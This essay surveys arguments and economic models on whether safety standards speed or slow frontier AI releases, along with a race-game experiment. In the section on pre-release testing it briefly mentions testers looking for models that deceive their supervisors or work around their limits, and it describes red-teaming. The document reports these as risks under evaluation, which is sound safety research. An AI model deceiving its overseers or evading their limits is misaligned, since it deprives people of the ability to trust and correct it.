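# Do safety standards speed up or slow down competitive AI releases?

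## What do the two sides claim?

A handful of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, train AI models that are among the most capable. These frontier developers compete for the same customers and investors. Before releasing a model, they test it for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone build a biological weapon. Testing takes time and money, and a company that tests for longer may reach the market after its rivals.

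Safety standards are stated requirements that a product or its maker must meet. Governments, industry bodies and the companies themselves can set them. People disagree about how they affect the pace of releases. The race-to-market argument is that firms cut safety testing because a rival that skips it will release first and take the sales. The standards-as-advantage argument is that if a standard binds every firm, firms will compete to meet it first, and safety work will win sales. Sceptics reply that a binding standard would mostly delay useful products.

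### What companies test before a release

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote in a June 2026 essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, that tests should cover cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control of AI systems, and automated research that could accelerate the other dangers. For cybersecurity, a tester might ask the model to find a software flaw and break in through it, then record how far it gets. For loss of control, testers look for signs that a model deceives its supervisors or works around the limits they set.

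Much of this work is red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke the model into harmful behaviour. Black-box testers see only the model's outputs, while white-box testers also have access to its internals. When testers succeed, the company adds a safeguard and tests again. Some developers also write a safety case, a structured argument, with evidence, that the remaining risk is acceptably small. Outside evaluators do part of the testing. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei promised one such team "ongoing, employee-like access" to Anthropic.

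No series of tests can prove that a model will never do harm, so someone has to decide when to stop testing, and a rival's launch date can influence that decision.

### The race-to-market argument

Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, put the argument simply in a 2025 article, *The RAISE Act can stop the AI industry's race to the bottom*. In his example, Company A spends six months on safety testing, while Company B spends three, launches first and takes market share. Company A cuts its testing to three months in the next cycle, then to two, then to one. Neither company wants to release a dangerous model, but Bores writes that a race to market "punishes them for being reasonable".

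In December 2025, Max Tegmark, an MIT professor and president of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, said that even well-meaning companies have an incentive to "always rush out new products before the competitor does" (Kulp, 2025, *It's 'kind of jarring'*). *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of the views of 272 experts, treats competitive dynamics as a risk in its own right. One anonymous expert in the study expected market forces to push firms to release models even when they know internally that outsized harms are probable.

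*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) briefly surveys economists' formal models of the same logic. Bores's argument holds only if launching early wins customers and those customers don't hold thin testing against the firm. If buyers left Company B on learning that it had tested for half as long, Company A would have no reason to cut its own testing.

Bores wants the law to set minimum safety standards. The RAISE Act, which he sponsored and the New York legislature passed in June 2025, covered companies that spend over $100 million training the most capable models. It required them to publish and follow a safety plan, disclose critical safety incidents, and hold back any model that their own tests showed posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm. The state's Attorney General could sue violators. Bores compares the bill with New York's cybersecurity rules for financial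 institutions, in force since 2017, and notes that Wall Street did not move to Delaware. The comparison is a fair answer to the fear that companies will leave, but it is weaker evidence about a race, since a bank does not lose a product launch by securing its customers' records.

Bores's description of the bill also includes no minimum testing period. Company B could publish a plan that calls for three months of testing, follow it and still launch first. Its rivals and customers could then read the plan, but it's unclear whether that would change anything.

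### Voluntary standards, disclosure, approval and certification

The answer therefore depends a good deal on the kind of standard. A voluntary standard binds only the companies that accept it. On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). The accord covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). Brookings' *With AI we need both competition and safety* makes the usual complaint about such commitments, that "voluntary means the absence of enforcement".

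A disclosure rule requires a company to publish or report its safety practices, but not to get permission before releasing a model. California's SB 53, a 2025 law, is a disclosure rule. The RAISE Act was mostly one too, but it also banned releasing a model that had failed its maker's own tests.

Under an approval rule, a company may not sell the product until a regulator or an authorised body has found that it meets the standard. Medicines are the familiar case. Carpenter and Ezell, in *An FDA for AI?* (2024), define this sort of regulation as a combination of minimum experiments and a government licence that depends on them. They also give reasons to think that a simple copy of it would suit frontier AI badly. (The FDA is the Food and Drug Administration, which decides whether a medicine may go on sale in the United States.)

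Certification is a finding by someone other than the maker that a product or process meets a standard. An approval rule can require it, or a company can seek it voluntarily as a mark of quality.

Real proposals do not always fit one category. In June 2026 Amodei asked for mandatory third-party testing of every model above a threshold of computing power, and for the government to have the power to block a model that presents unacceptable risks. This is close to an approval rule, but as Amodei describes it, a model that has gone through its tests seems free to be released unless the government objects, whereas a new medicine needs the regulator's approval first.

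### The standards-as-advantage argument

The Future of Life Institute's *Safety Standards Delivering Controllable and Beneficial AI Tools* (February 2025) makes the reverse claim most fully. It opens by arguing that an almost unregulated race to market rewards companies for cutting corners, and that voluntary commitments cannot help because firms will abandon them "rather than getting outcompeted". It proposes treating AI like other high-impact industries by requiring companies to show that their products are safe before selling them, as makers of cars, drugs and sandwiches must.

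To keep the burden proportionate, the institute sorts systems into tiers by three properties. A system is strong in autonomy if it can carry out many-step tasks without significant human oversight, in generality if it can handle a wide range of tasks it wasn't specifically trained for, and in intelligence if it matches human experts at what it does best. Its tier depends on how many of the three it is strong in. A separate cap applies to computing power, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic steps of computer arithmetic.

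| Risk tier | Systems covered | Condition for training | Condition for deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| RT0 | Weak in all three properties | None | None |
| RT1 | Strong in one | None | Safety audits by national authorities, including red-teaming |
| RT2 | Strong in two | Registration with a national authority | National authorities approve the company's assessment that the risk of major harm is below a set level |
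| RT3 | Strong in all three | A national authority approves the safety and security plan in advance | National authorities certify a formal verification that the system meets its specifications, including a kill-switch that nobody can remove |
| RT4 | Over 10²⁷ FLOP in training, or over 10²⁰ FLOP per second in use | Prohibited until an international agreement lifts the cap | Prohibited likewise |

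AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, falls in RT1 because it beats any human at its task but can do little else. The institute put OpenAI's o3, then a new model, in RT2.

The prediction about competition comes next. Far from hindering it, the institute writes, the tiers "will drive companies to innovate to meet requirements". Tegmark explained the mechanism in a late-2025 debate with the policy analyst Dean Ball, which appeared as The Cognitive Revolution's *Superintelligence*. In nuclear power, as Tegmark tells it, the government sets a limit on the risk of a meltdown and leaves the design of the reactor to the company. Whoever meets the limit first gets "the big bucks". (Tegmark put the limit at one meltdown in 10,000 years and the institute's document puts it at one in a million per year, so the number is best read as an illustration.)

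In Bores's example, this reasoning implies that Company B would gain nothing by stopping its tests at three months, because it could not sell a model that had not passed. The first-mover advantage, the extra profit from entering a market before one's rivals, would go to whichever company passed first. Companies would therefore have a financial reason to pay for research into quicker or more reliable ways of making models safe, even if they were no more public-spirited than before.

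A safety standard can spur competition only if companies believe they can meet it. That is a difficulty for RT3, which requires mathematical proof that a system is controllable, because the institute writes in the same document that "we have no idea how to control" such systems. These systems are no longer a remote prospect. By June 2026, Amodei reported, AI models were writing most of the code at major AI companies, and a general model that does expert work over many steps with little supervision seems strong in all three properties. For a model like that, the proposal would amount to a ban until someone invents the proof. Tegmark might not mind, since he argued in the same debate for prohibiting superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely. The claim that standards spur competition is much easier to believe for RT2, which requires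 a company to argue that its risk estimate is low enough.

Others use similar language for something milder. Brookings wants a system in which the market rewards firms for exceeding a baseline as well as for meeting it. Amodei calls Anthropic's strategy a "Race to the Top", the same phrase the institute uses, but the mechanism is different and does not require a law. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he described it as setting an example and letting "market-like forces" spread it. Recruits tell the companies they turned down which safety practice made them choose Anthropic, and those companies then take an interest in the practice. Amodei adds that the strategy does not mean rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI.

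### Why many people hold both views

The two arguments do not directly conflict, because the race-to-market argument describes a market without common rules and the standards-as-advantage argument describes a market with them. Tegmark's remark about rushed products comes from the same interview as a call for "an FDA for AI". Amodei calls the commercial race to the bottom "very real" and proposes principles for legislation. Dave Karpf, a critic of the industry who thinks Amodei already has too much power, agrees on this point. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) calls an unencumbered race for market share a recipe for the worst outcomes and says that regulation shapes market incentives.

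One can also accept the diagnosis and doubt the cure, and that is where most of the real disagreement lies.

### The sceptics

Ball, a former White House adviser who helped to write the US government's AI Action Plan, argued against approval rules in the debate with Tegmark. A regulator can approve an aircraft because its maker can make definite statements about the parts, such as the chemistry of a turbine blade. Ball doubts that anyone can yet make such statements about a general-purpose model. Ball also argues that the regulator's remit would tend to grow because the technology is so general. For example, threatened industries could use a rule that a model must not cause job losses to block changes that would benefit most people. Ball thinks standards that officials write before anyone has experience of the technology tend to be "unrealistic and burdensome", and that good standards develop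 from practice over a decade or more.

Tegmark accepted that societies learned to manage cars and fire by learning from mistakes, but replied that this method stops being sensible once even one mistake is too many. Ball conceded that lawsuits cannot deter a disaster whose cost exceeds everything the company owns. They therefore disagree partly about how likely a catastrophe is and how soon it might happen.

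Ball opposes compulsory approval but not safety standards in general. They supported SB 53 after deciding that a new generation of reasoning models had made biological and cyber risks more plausible. Earlier, Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, proposed that private bodies under government oversight certify developers who opt in. A certified developer would gain protection from some lawsuits over its customers' misuse of its models. This is another way to reward safety work, and it would not delay developers who decline certification.

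Other sceptics worry more about the harm from delay. Castro (2026), in *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety*, accepts that worries about cyberattacks are legitimate but calls government approval the wrong response. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* warns against putting medical and scientific uses "behind a bureaucratic gate", and argues that delaying one frontier model could do more damage than delaying a treatment, since so much of the economy might use it. Sceptics also expect approval rules to favour large incumbents and foreign rivals.

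### What "faster" and "slower" can mean

Part of the disagreement is over wording, because "speed" can refer to four different things. Suppose both of Bores's companies finish training on the same day, and a new rule requires an amount of testing that currently takes six months.

The rule delays any release. Company B would have launched after three months, but now nobody can launch before the sixth month unless someone finds a quicker way to do the same tests. This is the delay that Castro and Ball have in mind, and some supporters of common standards openly accept it. Huamani and Chan (2026) reported in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in September 2026 that AI progress "should be slower than it otherwise could be" because safety cases and monitoring have significant costs.

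The standards-as-advantage argument is about the date of the first release that meets the standard, which a rule can make earlier. Once competition has cut Company A's testing to three months, no model on the market meets the standard, and without a rule perhaps none ever will. With the rule, one arrives at month six, or at month four if Company A works out how to run the same tests faster.

In the example, the safety work done per release doubles from three months' worth to six. This work is better measured in tests and safeguards than in months, because a company that automated its testing would otherwise seem to have become less careful. More work does not always make a model safer. Castro denies in the paper's title that it would, and if Castro is right, there is no benefit in getting the first compliant model earlier.

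Certification can also affect how quickly buyers adopt a product. A hospital might leave an uncertified model unused for a year but start using a certified one within weeks, so the later release would reach patients sooner. Noema's *We Need An FDA For Artificial Intelligence* credits the 1938 law that gave the FDA power to review drugs before sale with building public trust in medicines. If AI's buyers do not care about certification, though, faster adoption will not offset the three-month delay.

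## Why would a company that values safety cut testing?

Suppose two firms finish training similar models on the same day, and each must either run its full safety tests or skip them. The first to release earns 100 and the second earns 20. If they release together, each earns 60. A firm that skips its tests releases before a rival that runs them, but it can expect to lose 15 to accidents through lawsuits, repairs and customers who leave. The table shows what each firm earns after subtracting expected accident losses.

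| | Rival tests | Rival skips |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm tests** | 60 | 20 |
| **Firm skips** | 85 | 45 |

If the rival tests, skipping earns 85 (100 less 15) and testing earns 60. If the rival skips, skipping earns 45 (60 less 15) and testing earns 20. Skipping earns 25 more in both cases, so it is the better choice whatever the rival does. The same is true for the rival, so both firms skip and earn 45 each, when they would have earned 60 each if both had tested. Neither firm can earn more by returning to testing on its own, so this outcome is an equilibrium. Economists call this kind of game a prisoner's dilemma.

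Releasing faster creates no extra sales here. The two firms take in a combined 120 whether or not they test, and when both skip testing, they lose 30 of that to accidents.

A firm that skips testing releases faster and earns 40 more, before accident costs, than if it had tested. It earns 100 instead of 60 if its rival tests, or 60 instead of 20 if its rival also skips. Each firm therefore does better by skipping as long as its own accident cost is below 40. Above 40, both firms test voluntarily.

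The managers may care about safety for its own sake. Suppose they would give up 10 to avoid exposing the public to an untested model. Skipping tests now costs them 25 instead of 15, but they still skip because being the only firm to test would leave them with 20. They may dislike this result and even ask for a law against it. Harm to outsiders that the firm neither pays for nor cares about is an externality and is not included in the table. Accidents could cost the public 500 without changing any of the table's numbers.

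The result also depends on a large first-mover advantage. If the first firm earned 75 and the second 45, speed would be worth only 15 and the firms would gain nothing by skipping tests. Laboratory experiments have tested whether people play such games this way, but in their models the economists mostly assume they do and study what makes the pressure stronger or weaker.

### Why accidents may cost a firm too little

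Drug companies also gain from launching early, but they generally don't keep cutting safety to beat each other to market. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, 2019) think the most likely reason is that regulation, liability and customers make those companies bear more of the cost of a failure. In the two-firm game, this amounts to raising the 15 above 40.

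The three authors, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, gave several reasons to expect less of this pressure in AI. Buyers can't easily tell how risky a model is, so they can't pay less for a riskier one. Companies have trouble measuring the risk too, and an overconfident company will spend too little on safety in good faith. Much of the harm may fall on people who never bought the product. A large enough disaster could also cost more than the company owns, and a company cannot lose more than everything. As for regulators, they would need a detailed understanding of the technology, and companies that dislike a national rule can often move. (Askell and her co-authors wrote before laws such as California's SB 53 existed.)

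They then asked when a firm should cooperate, meaning run its tests in the expectation that others will. Let p be the probability that the rival tests. In the two-firm game, testing is worth 60p + 20(1 − p) and skipping is worth 85p + 45(1 − p). Skipping is worth 25 more for every value of p, so a firm will skip even if it is certain that its rival will test.

Trust begins to matter once the payoffs change. Suppose customers shun a firm that skips its tests while its rival runs them, so that a lone skipper ends up with 50 instead of 85. Skipping is then worth 50p + 45(1 − p), and testing is better if p is above five-sevenths, or about 71%. Askell and colleagues list trust as one of five factors that help cooperation. The other four are changes to the payoffs:

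- a higher value when everyone cooperates
- a smaller loss for a firm that cooperates alone
- a smaller gain for a firm that defects alone
- a larger loss when everyone defects

They expect the pressure to be worst between close frontrunners, because a small cut in testing can then change who wins. OpenAI had addressed this case in 2018, when it promised to stop competing with, and start assisting, a safety-conscious project that came close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) first. (AGI is, roughly, AI that can do most of the intellectual work that people do.)

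Askell and colleagues say they analyze pessimistic scenarios in which moving first brings at least a moderate advantage, and they accept that it may bring none. A later entrant can copy the leader's research, learn from the leader's customers and wait until the rules are clear. Firms that compete repeatedly also have more reason to cooperate than firms that compete once, because a rival can retaliate next time. Frontier developers now release models several times a year, so they have many chances to retaliate if they can tell which tests their rivals skipped.

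### More rivals, and more knowledge about them

A company can run fewer tests without skipping them all. In the model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), each competitor chooses how much safety to give up.

In their model, n teams race to build the first true AI. Each team has a capability between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is "enmity" and ranges from 0, when a team does not mind who wins, to 1, when it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

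Suppose no team knows anybody's capability, including its own. If a team trims its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of letting a rival win is worth s × e, so the gain is εse/μ. Against this, the team adds ε to the chance of disaster in the cases where it would have won anyway, which are one in n, so the cost is ε/n. It stops trimming when the two are equal, and that gives

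s = μ/(en),

or complete safety if the formula comes to more than 1. With e = 1 and μ = 1, two teams choose a safety level of one half and the chance of disaster is 50%. Five teams choose one fifth, and the chance is 80%. If enmity is only 0.5, two teams take full precautions.

The teams take more risks when they know more. The table applies Armstrong and colleagues' formulas with e = 1 and μ = 2.

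| What each team knows | Chance of disaster, two teams | Chance of disaster, five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

A team that knows it is weak also knows it can win the race only by being reckless. A leader has to cut safety to stay in front if it sees a rival just behind, but it can be careful if its lead is long. A team that knows nothing about where it or its rivals stand can't tell when cutting safety would help it win.

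Adding teams usually raises the chance of disaster, but can lower it when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than risk-taking. Under those conditions, a weak and reckless team is less likely to win in a larger field. With e = 0.5 and μ = 6, the chance of disaster falls from about 2% with two teams to about 0.5% with five.

These results assume a race with one finish line, in which the teams choose their level of safety once and cannot react to each other afterwards. They also depend heavily on the level of enmity. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates the model for companies and suggests that a firm might prefer a rival's victory to a disaster because the advantage of being first may be modest, or because the disaster may damage the economy in which the firm sells its products. Two software companies with overlapping customers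 seem less likely than two hostile states to have an enmity near 1.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Speed raises a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, while safety lowers the risk of catastrophe but delays AGI's arrival. If a fixed pool of resources is split among more firms, the industry as a whole moves resources from safety to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous.

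They also identify a critical market size, the number of firms at which the expected value of achieving AGI turns from positive to negative. Suppose safe AGI is worth 100 to whoever builds it and a catastrophe costs every firm 100. With few firms, the chance of catastrophe might be 40%, so the expected value of achieving AGI is 60 − 40 = 20. If more firms enter and the chance rises to 60%, the expected value falls to 40 − 60 = −20. A firm that drops out at that point gives up its chance of the prize but still faces the catastrophe its rivals may cause. Dziuda says in *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, a University of Chicago article about the paper, that firms in this position "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins".

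Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI closer. When the number of firms is below the same threshold, it also makes AGI safer, because firms spend some of the extra resources on safety, but above the threshold it makes AGI more dangerous. A cap on computing power could therefore make AGI less safe in a market with few firms.

Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors offer more reason for hope about a single firm's restraint than the two-firm game does. In their analysis, if one company can credibly commit to moving more slowly, its competitors slow down too. Estimating how much they slow down requires a more detailed model.

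### The price of a month's delay

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, by the economist Li Gan, asks how much safety a month's delay must add before a company will accept it. In Gan's model, each company decides what share of its computing power to use for making its AI more capable. The model covers a "takeoff period", which begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. During this period, any company's research can cause a catastrophe that wipes out the value of all the companies. Delay helps by giving safety researchers more time to learn, but it also means living longer with AI systems that are already dangerous.

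Call V the value of a month, meaning the amount by which one more month of delay lowers the accumulated risk. Suppose first that a common rule slows every company equally. The delay lowers the industry's risk by V. It costs r, the monthly rate at which the companies discount later income. It has no other cost to them as a group, because one of them will win the market whatever the common speed. They should accept the month if

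V ≥ r.

Now let one of N companies consider the delay alone. Its research accounts for only 1/N of the danger, so the risk falls by V/N. It still pays r, and it also loses ground to its rivals. Each month of head start multiplies a company's odds against a rival by e^κ (e here is the mathematical constant), so κ measures how strongly the market rewards arriving early. The prize for market leadership makes up a share π of everything the companies stand to earn. If they start level, a month's delay costs one of them a fraction κ(N − 1)π/N of its expected payoff. It accepts the month only if V/N ≥ r + κ(N − 1)π/N. Multiplying by N gives

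V ≥ Nr + κ(N − 1)π.

Gan's illustration has three companies, with r at 0.25% a month, κ at 0.075 and π at one half. With that κ, a company one year ahead of two rivals that are level with each other has a 55% chance of winning the prize, up from one third if all three were level. Under a common rule, the companies accept a month's delay if it lowers the accumulated risk by 0.25%. In a race, each company requires a reduction of 8.3%, or 33 times as much. Of that 8.3%, 0.25 points come from ordinary impatience, 0.5 points from each company counting only its own third of the danger, and the other 7.5 points from the contest for the prize.

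| | Share of computing power in capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three companies racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Common rule, delay of at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Three companies, prize independent of speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule, no limit on delay | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

One company's restraint achieves much less than a common rule. If a single company slows to the pace it would keep under the rule, its two rivals also slow down, as Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors predict, but they cut research only from 50% to 35% of their computing power. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, about 27% of the reduction the rule would achieve. Near the starting point, rivals can even speed up when one company slows, if the prize is small compared with the rest of the companies' value.

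Gan finds that the race would also slow if every company published its capability research immediately, because none could get ahead and each would have to weigh the whole danger that its work adds. In practice, companies publish late and withhold some of their research, and foreign rivals read what they publish.

Gan inferred the strength of the contest rather than measuring it. The paper assumes that racing companies put half their computing power into research, then calculates how strong the contest must be to make them do so. The finding is therefore conditional. If companies race that hard despite so much danger, impatience and the shared danger are too weak to explain it, and something like a contest must be involved.

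The contest's share of the blame is less certain because it depends on which cause is removed first. Removing the contest first lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 12%. Making each company count all the danger it creates, with the contest still running, lowers it to 33%. The contest therefore explains 91% of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule if it is removed first, and 39% if it is removed second. The average is 65%.

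The 75% comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and most experts would give a far lower figure. Gan cites surveys in which the median AI researcher puts the chance of a catastrophe at 5 to 10%. If the chance at full speed is 25%, racing companies still require a risk reduction of 1.7% a month, about seven times the figure under a common rule. Below about 12%, the calibration no longer works, because impatience and the shared danger alone would make companies move faster than the assumed speed.

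Gan's model holds each company's safety effort fixed, so the companies choose how fast to go but not how much to test. In the model, making them all spend more on safety lowers the risk, but they also race harder, which offsets part of the reduction. The common rule maximises only the companies' joint value. A rule that also counted losses to everyone else would presumably be slower still.

### Is it really a prisoner's dilemma?

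In the two-firm game, a firm that skipped its tests paid for its own accidents. The game changes if an accident hurts both firms regardless of who caused it. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, analyse this case in a RAND report about two countries, though the arithmetic would be the same for companies. Whoever develops AGI first gets A and the other gets B. If either country accelerates, both pay c. A cautious country facing an accelerating rival comes first with probability x, which is less than one half. Accelerating is the better choice, whatever the other does, when

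(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c.

With prizes of 100 and 20 and a cautious player that never wins, the left side is 40, the same threshold as before. Above 40, when accidents are private, each firm tests regardless of what the other does. When accidents are shared, a country whose rival is already accelerating bears c either way, so it may as well compete for the prize. This creates two equilibria, one in which both countries hold back and one in which both accelerate. Both countries prefer the first, but each will hold back only if it expects the other to do the same. Game theorists call this a coordination game, and the stag hunt is a well-known version.

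The online essay *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* argues that the race to superintelligence is a stag hunt in which each side can build or pause. If both pause, nothing changes and each gets 0. If one side wins with an AI that stays under control, the winner gets W and the loser gets −W. With probability q, the winner loses control and both sides get −DW, because doom is D times as bad as winning is good. If the other side pauses, building alone is worth (1 − q)W − qDW. This is negative, so pausing is better, when q is above 1/(1 + D). That threshold is 10% if doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, and 1% if it is 99 times as bad. The essay notes that Amodei and Elon Musk have both put the chance at 10% or more, so by their own estimates an agreement to pause could hold if each side were sure the other would pause.

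The algebra is right. The common claim that restraint makes sense only if doom is more likely than not holds only for someone who thinks doom is exactly as bad as winning is good. A reader of the essay objected that some people might value winning that highly, for example because they hope superintelligence will save them from ageing and death.

Applying the result to safety tests raises a bigger problem. A company deciding whether to drop three months of testing has to consider how much those months would lower the risk from one model, which is far smaller than its estimate of doom from AI in general. If the tests would lower the chance of catastrophe by a tenth of a percentage point, the company is well below the crossover even when doom is 99 times as bad as winning is good, so it is back in a prisoner's dilemma. It can therefore believe, without contradicting itself, that the whole industry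 should slow down and that its own next model should ship on time.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) goes further and argues that the size of a shared catastrophe does not deter racing, because the risk appears in every player's payoff and cancels out of the condition for when to deploy. The same cancellation occurs in the RAND game once the rival is accelerating, since the firm then loses c whether or not it accelerates, but not while the rival is still holding back. The disagreement is therefore about whether a player can prevent the catastrophe by holding back or whether someone else would cause it anyway.

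*Against racing to AGI* (2025) makes a related objection to the advocates of racing. It accepts that the situation they describe is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side should race whatever the other does. But it argues that they exaggerate the rewards of winning and that racing makes rivals more likely to race. If racing does have that effect, a player cannot treat its rival's choice as fixed.

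### When restraint enforces itself

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study when two profit-maximising firms that can watch and respond to each other would slow down to a safe pace without government involvement.

Each firm can change its speed at any moment, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (the maximum). A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research and society's preparations, rises at a fixed speed g, which is below 1. Neither firm is in danger while both stay at or below the threshold. Once the leading firm is above it, a disaster can happen at any time and would permanently end both firms' profits. The danger may grow as the leader moves further above the threshold. A firm's profit grows with its own capability at rate α and shrinks with its rival's at the smaller rate β.

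If both firms race, their profits grow at α − β. If both keep to the threshold, which Fudenberg and Koh call pacing, their profits grow at g(α − β). Racing together therefore adds (1 − g)(α − β) to growth. A firm that slows down while its rival races gives up more growth, (1 − g)α. These two amounts divide the possible outcomes into three ranges. The hazard in the table is a single rate that summarizes the danger two racing firms would face.

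| Hazard | Outcome | Range if α = 2, β = 1, g = ½ |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Firms race, and lasting restraint is impossible | Below 0.5 |
| Between the two amounts | Racing and pacing are both equilibria | 0.5 to 1 |
| Above (1 − g)α | Pacing is an equilibrium and all-out racing is not | Above 1 |

At low hazard, both firms earn more by racing, so they aren't trapped in a race they would rather avoid. Outsiders may still be badly hurt, because the firms count only their own lost profits. At medium hazard, both firms would prefer that they both slow down, but the outcome depends on what each expects of the other. In one worked example, the hazard is 0.9 and one firm has a small lead. If its rival will slow down too, slowing down brings lasting safety. If its rival will race regardless, the leader earns 0.3448 per unit of its initial profit by racing and 0.3396 by slowing down,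 so it races. At high hazard, the leader does better by slowing down for a while, even if its rival never does.

Pacing holds because each firm knows that if either departs from the threshold, both will race from then on. For hazards up to the top of the middle range, Fudenberg and Koh prove that this threat can sustain pacing whenever both firms earn more by pacing than by racing. In the two-firm game, by contrast, both firms would have preferred to test, but neither could. Pacing is easier to sustain when safety research progresses faster and when firms are more patient about future profits.

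This seems to contradict Gan's model, in which a voluntary pledge to slow down collapses. The main reason is that Gan's companies each choose one research share and keep it for the whole period, so nobody can punish a company that breaks a pledge. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, companies can respond at once. Real companies fall somewhere in between, since they can move computing power between projects fairly quickly but may not know that they have a reason to.

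Restraint is also self-enforcing only if the potential disaster would ruin both firms and they agree on how likely it is. A company that privately thinks the risk is low will see no reason to slow down. Most of the problems that safety tests catch are too small to ruin both firms. If a chatbot leaks its users' data, the rival survives and may well pick up the customers. The original two-firm game remains the better guide to accidents of that size.

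Companies use new AI models internally before releasing them, so Fudenberg and Koh extend their model to have a rival learn of a firm's progress only after a delay. During the delay, a firm can race in secret and build a lead that its rival can't undo. A longer delay makes this more tempting. If the hazard is low, pacing fails however short the delay is. If the hazard is moderate, pacing holds only when the delay is below a certain limit, and if it is high, pacing holds regardless of the delay.

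Armstrong and his co-authors found that a race becomes more dangerous when teams know their rivals' capabilities. In their model, each team chooses only once, so it can use this knowledge only to work out how much safety it must give up to win. Firms that choose repeatedly can use it to check that a rival is keeping its side of a bargain, which makes restraint possible. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could gain by committing to reveal their internal progress, for example through outside evaluators such as METR who work inside the company. Amodei's promise to give an outside team much the same access as employees would be a step in this direction, provided that Anthropic's rivals learn what the team finds.

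## Do competitors in fact cut safety work?

The race models assume that people give up safety when speed is rewarded. Researchers have tested this on volunteers playing a race game and on scientists racing to publish. For AI companies, the evidence is mostly journalism and the companies' own documents. This evidence is harder to interpret because frontier developers always have rivals, which makes it difficult to tell whether competition caused a particular decision.

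### A race game with 338 players

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, recruited volunteers online, paired them and told each to act as a company competing with the other to develop a technology. Their analysis covers 338 people. In every round, both players chose a safe or an unsafe step at the same time. A safe step moved a player forward by 1 and an unsafe step by 1.5. Unsafe steps also earned more points immediately. If the rival chose a safe step, an unsafe step earned 2.4 points and a safe step earned 1. If the rival chose an unsafe step, an unsafe step earned 2 points and a safe step earned 0.6.

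The game ran for at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one, so it lasted nine rounds on average and players didn't know which round would be the last. The player who had moved further won 100 points, and tied players shared them.

Players who won or tied could lose everything they had earned in the game if they had a setback. The chance of a setback was the share of their steps that were unsafe, multiplied by a cap of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. In the 60% group, for example, a winner who had taken unsafe steps in half the rounds had a 30% chance of one. The table applies these rules to a nine-round game.

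| Expected points for a player | Cap of 10% | Cap of 60% | Cap of 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both players always safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Both players always unsafe | 61 | 27 | 7 |
| One unsafe step against a rival who takes none | 109 | 103 | 99 |

Racing leaves both players slightly better off at the 10% cap but much worse off at the higher caps. A single unsafe step against a safe rival is almost equally tempting at every cap, because it wins the whole prize with at most a 10% chance of losing it.

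Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions. They expected people to play more safely under a 90% cap than under a 60% cap, and people who like risk, as measured by an earlier choice among gambles, to take more unsafe steps. Instead, unsafe play was common and almost equally frequent at the two caps, and attitudes to risk did not predict it. The similarity between the caps is surprising because the equilibrium in the researchers' simplified version of the game is unsafe play at 60% and safe play at 90%. They added the 10% group later to look for a bigger contrast, but from the second round on, that group did not differ significantly from the others either.

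They then searched the 2,888 decisions made after the first round for other patterns. The clearest was that players copied their rivals. Among players who were level with their rival and had just played safe, the odds of taking an unsafe step were about 1.8 times as high if the rival's last step had been unsafe as if it had been safe. Players who opened with an unsafe step also tended to take more unsafe steps later.

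The evidence on falling behind, which gives the paper its title, is weaker. After a round in which both players had been safe, each full step of lead lowered a player's odds of an unsafe choice by about a quarter. That result is barely statistically significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113). When a player's last step had been unsafe and their rival's had been safe, the estimates suggest that being ahead made another unsafe choice slightly more likely.

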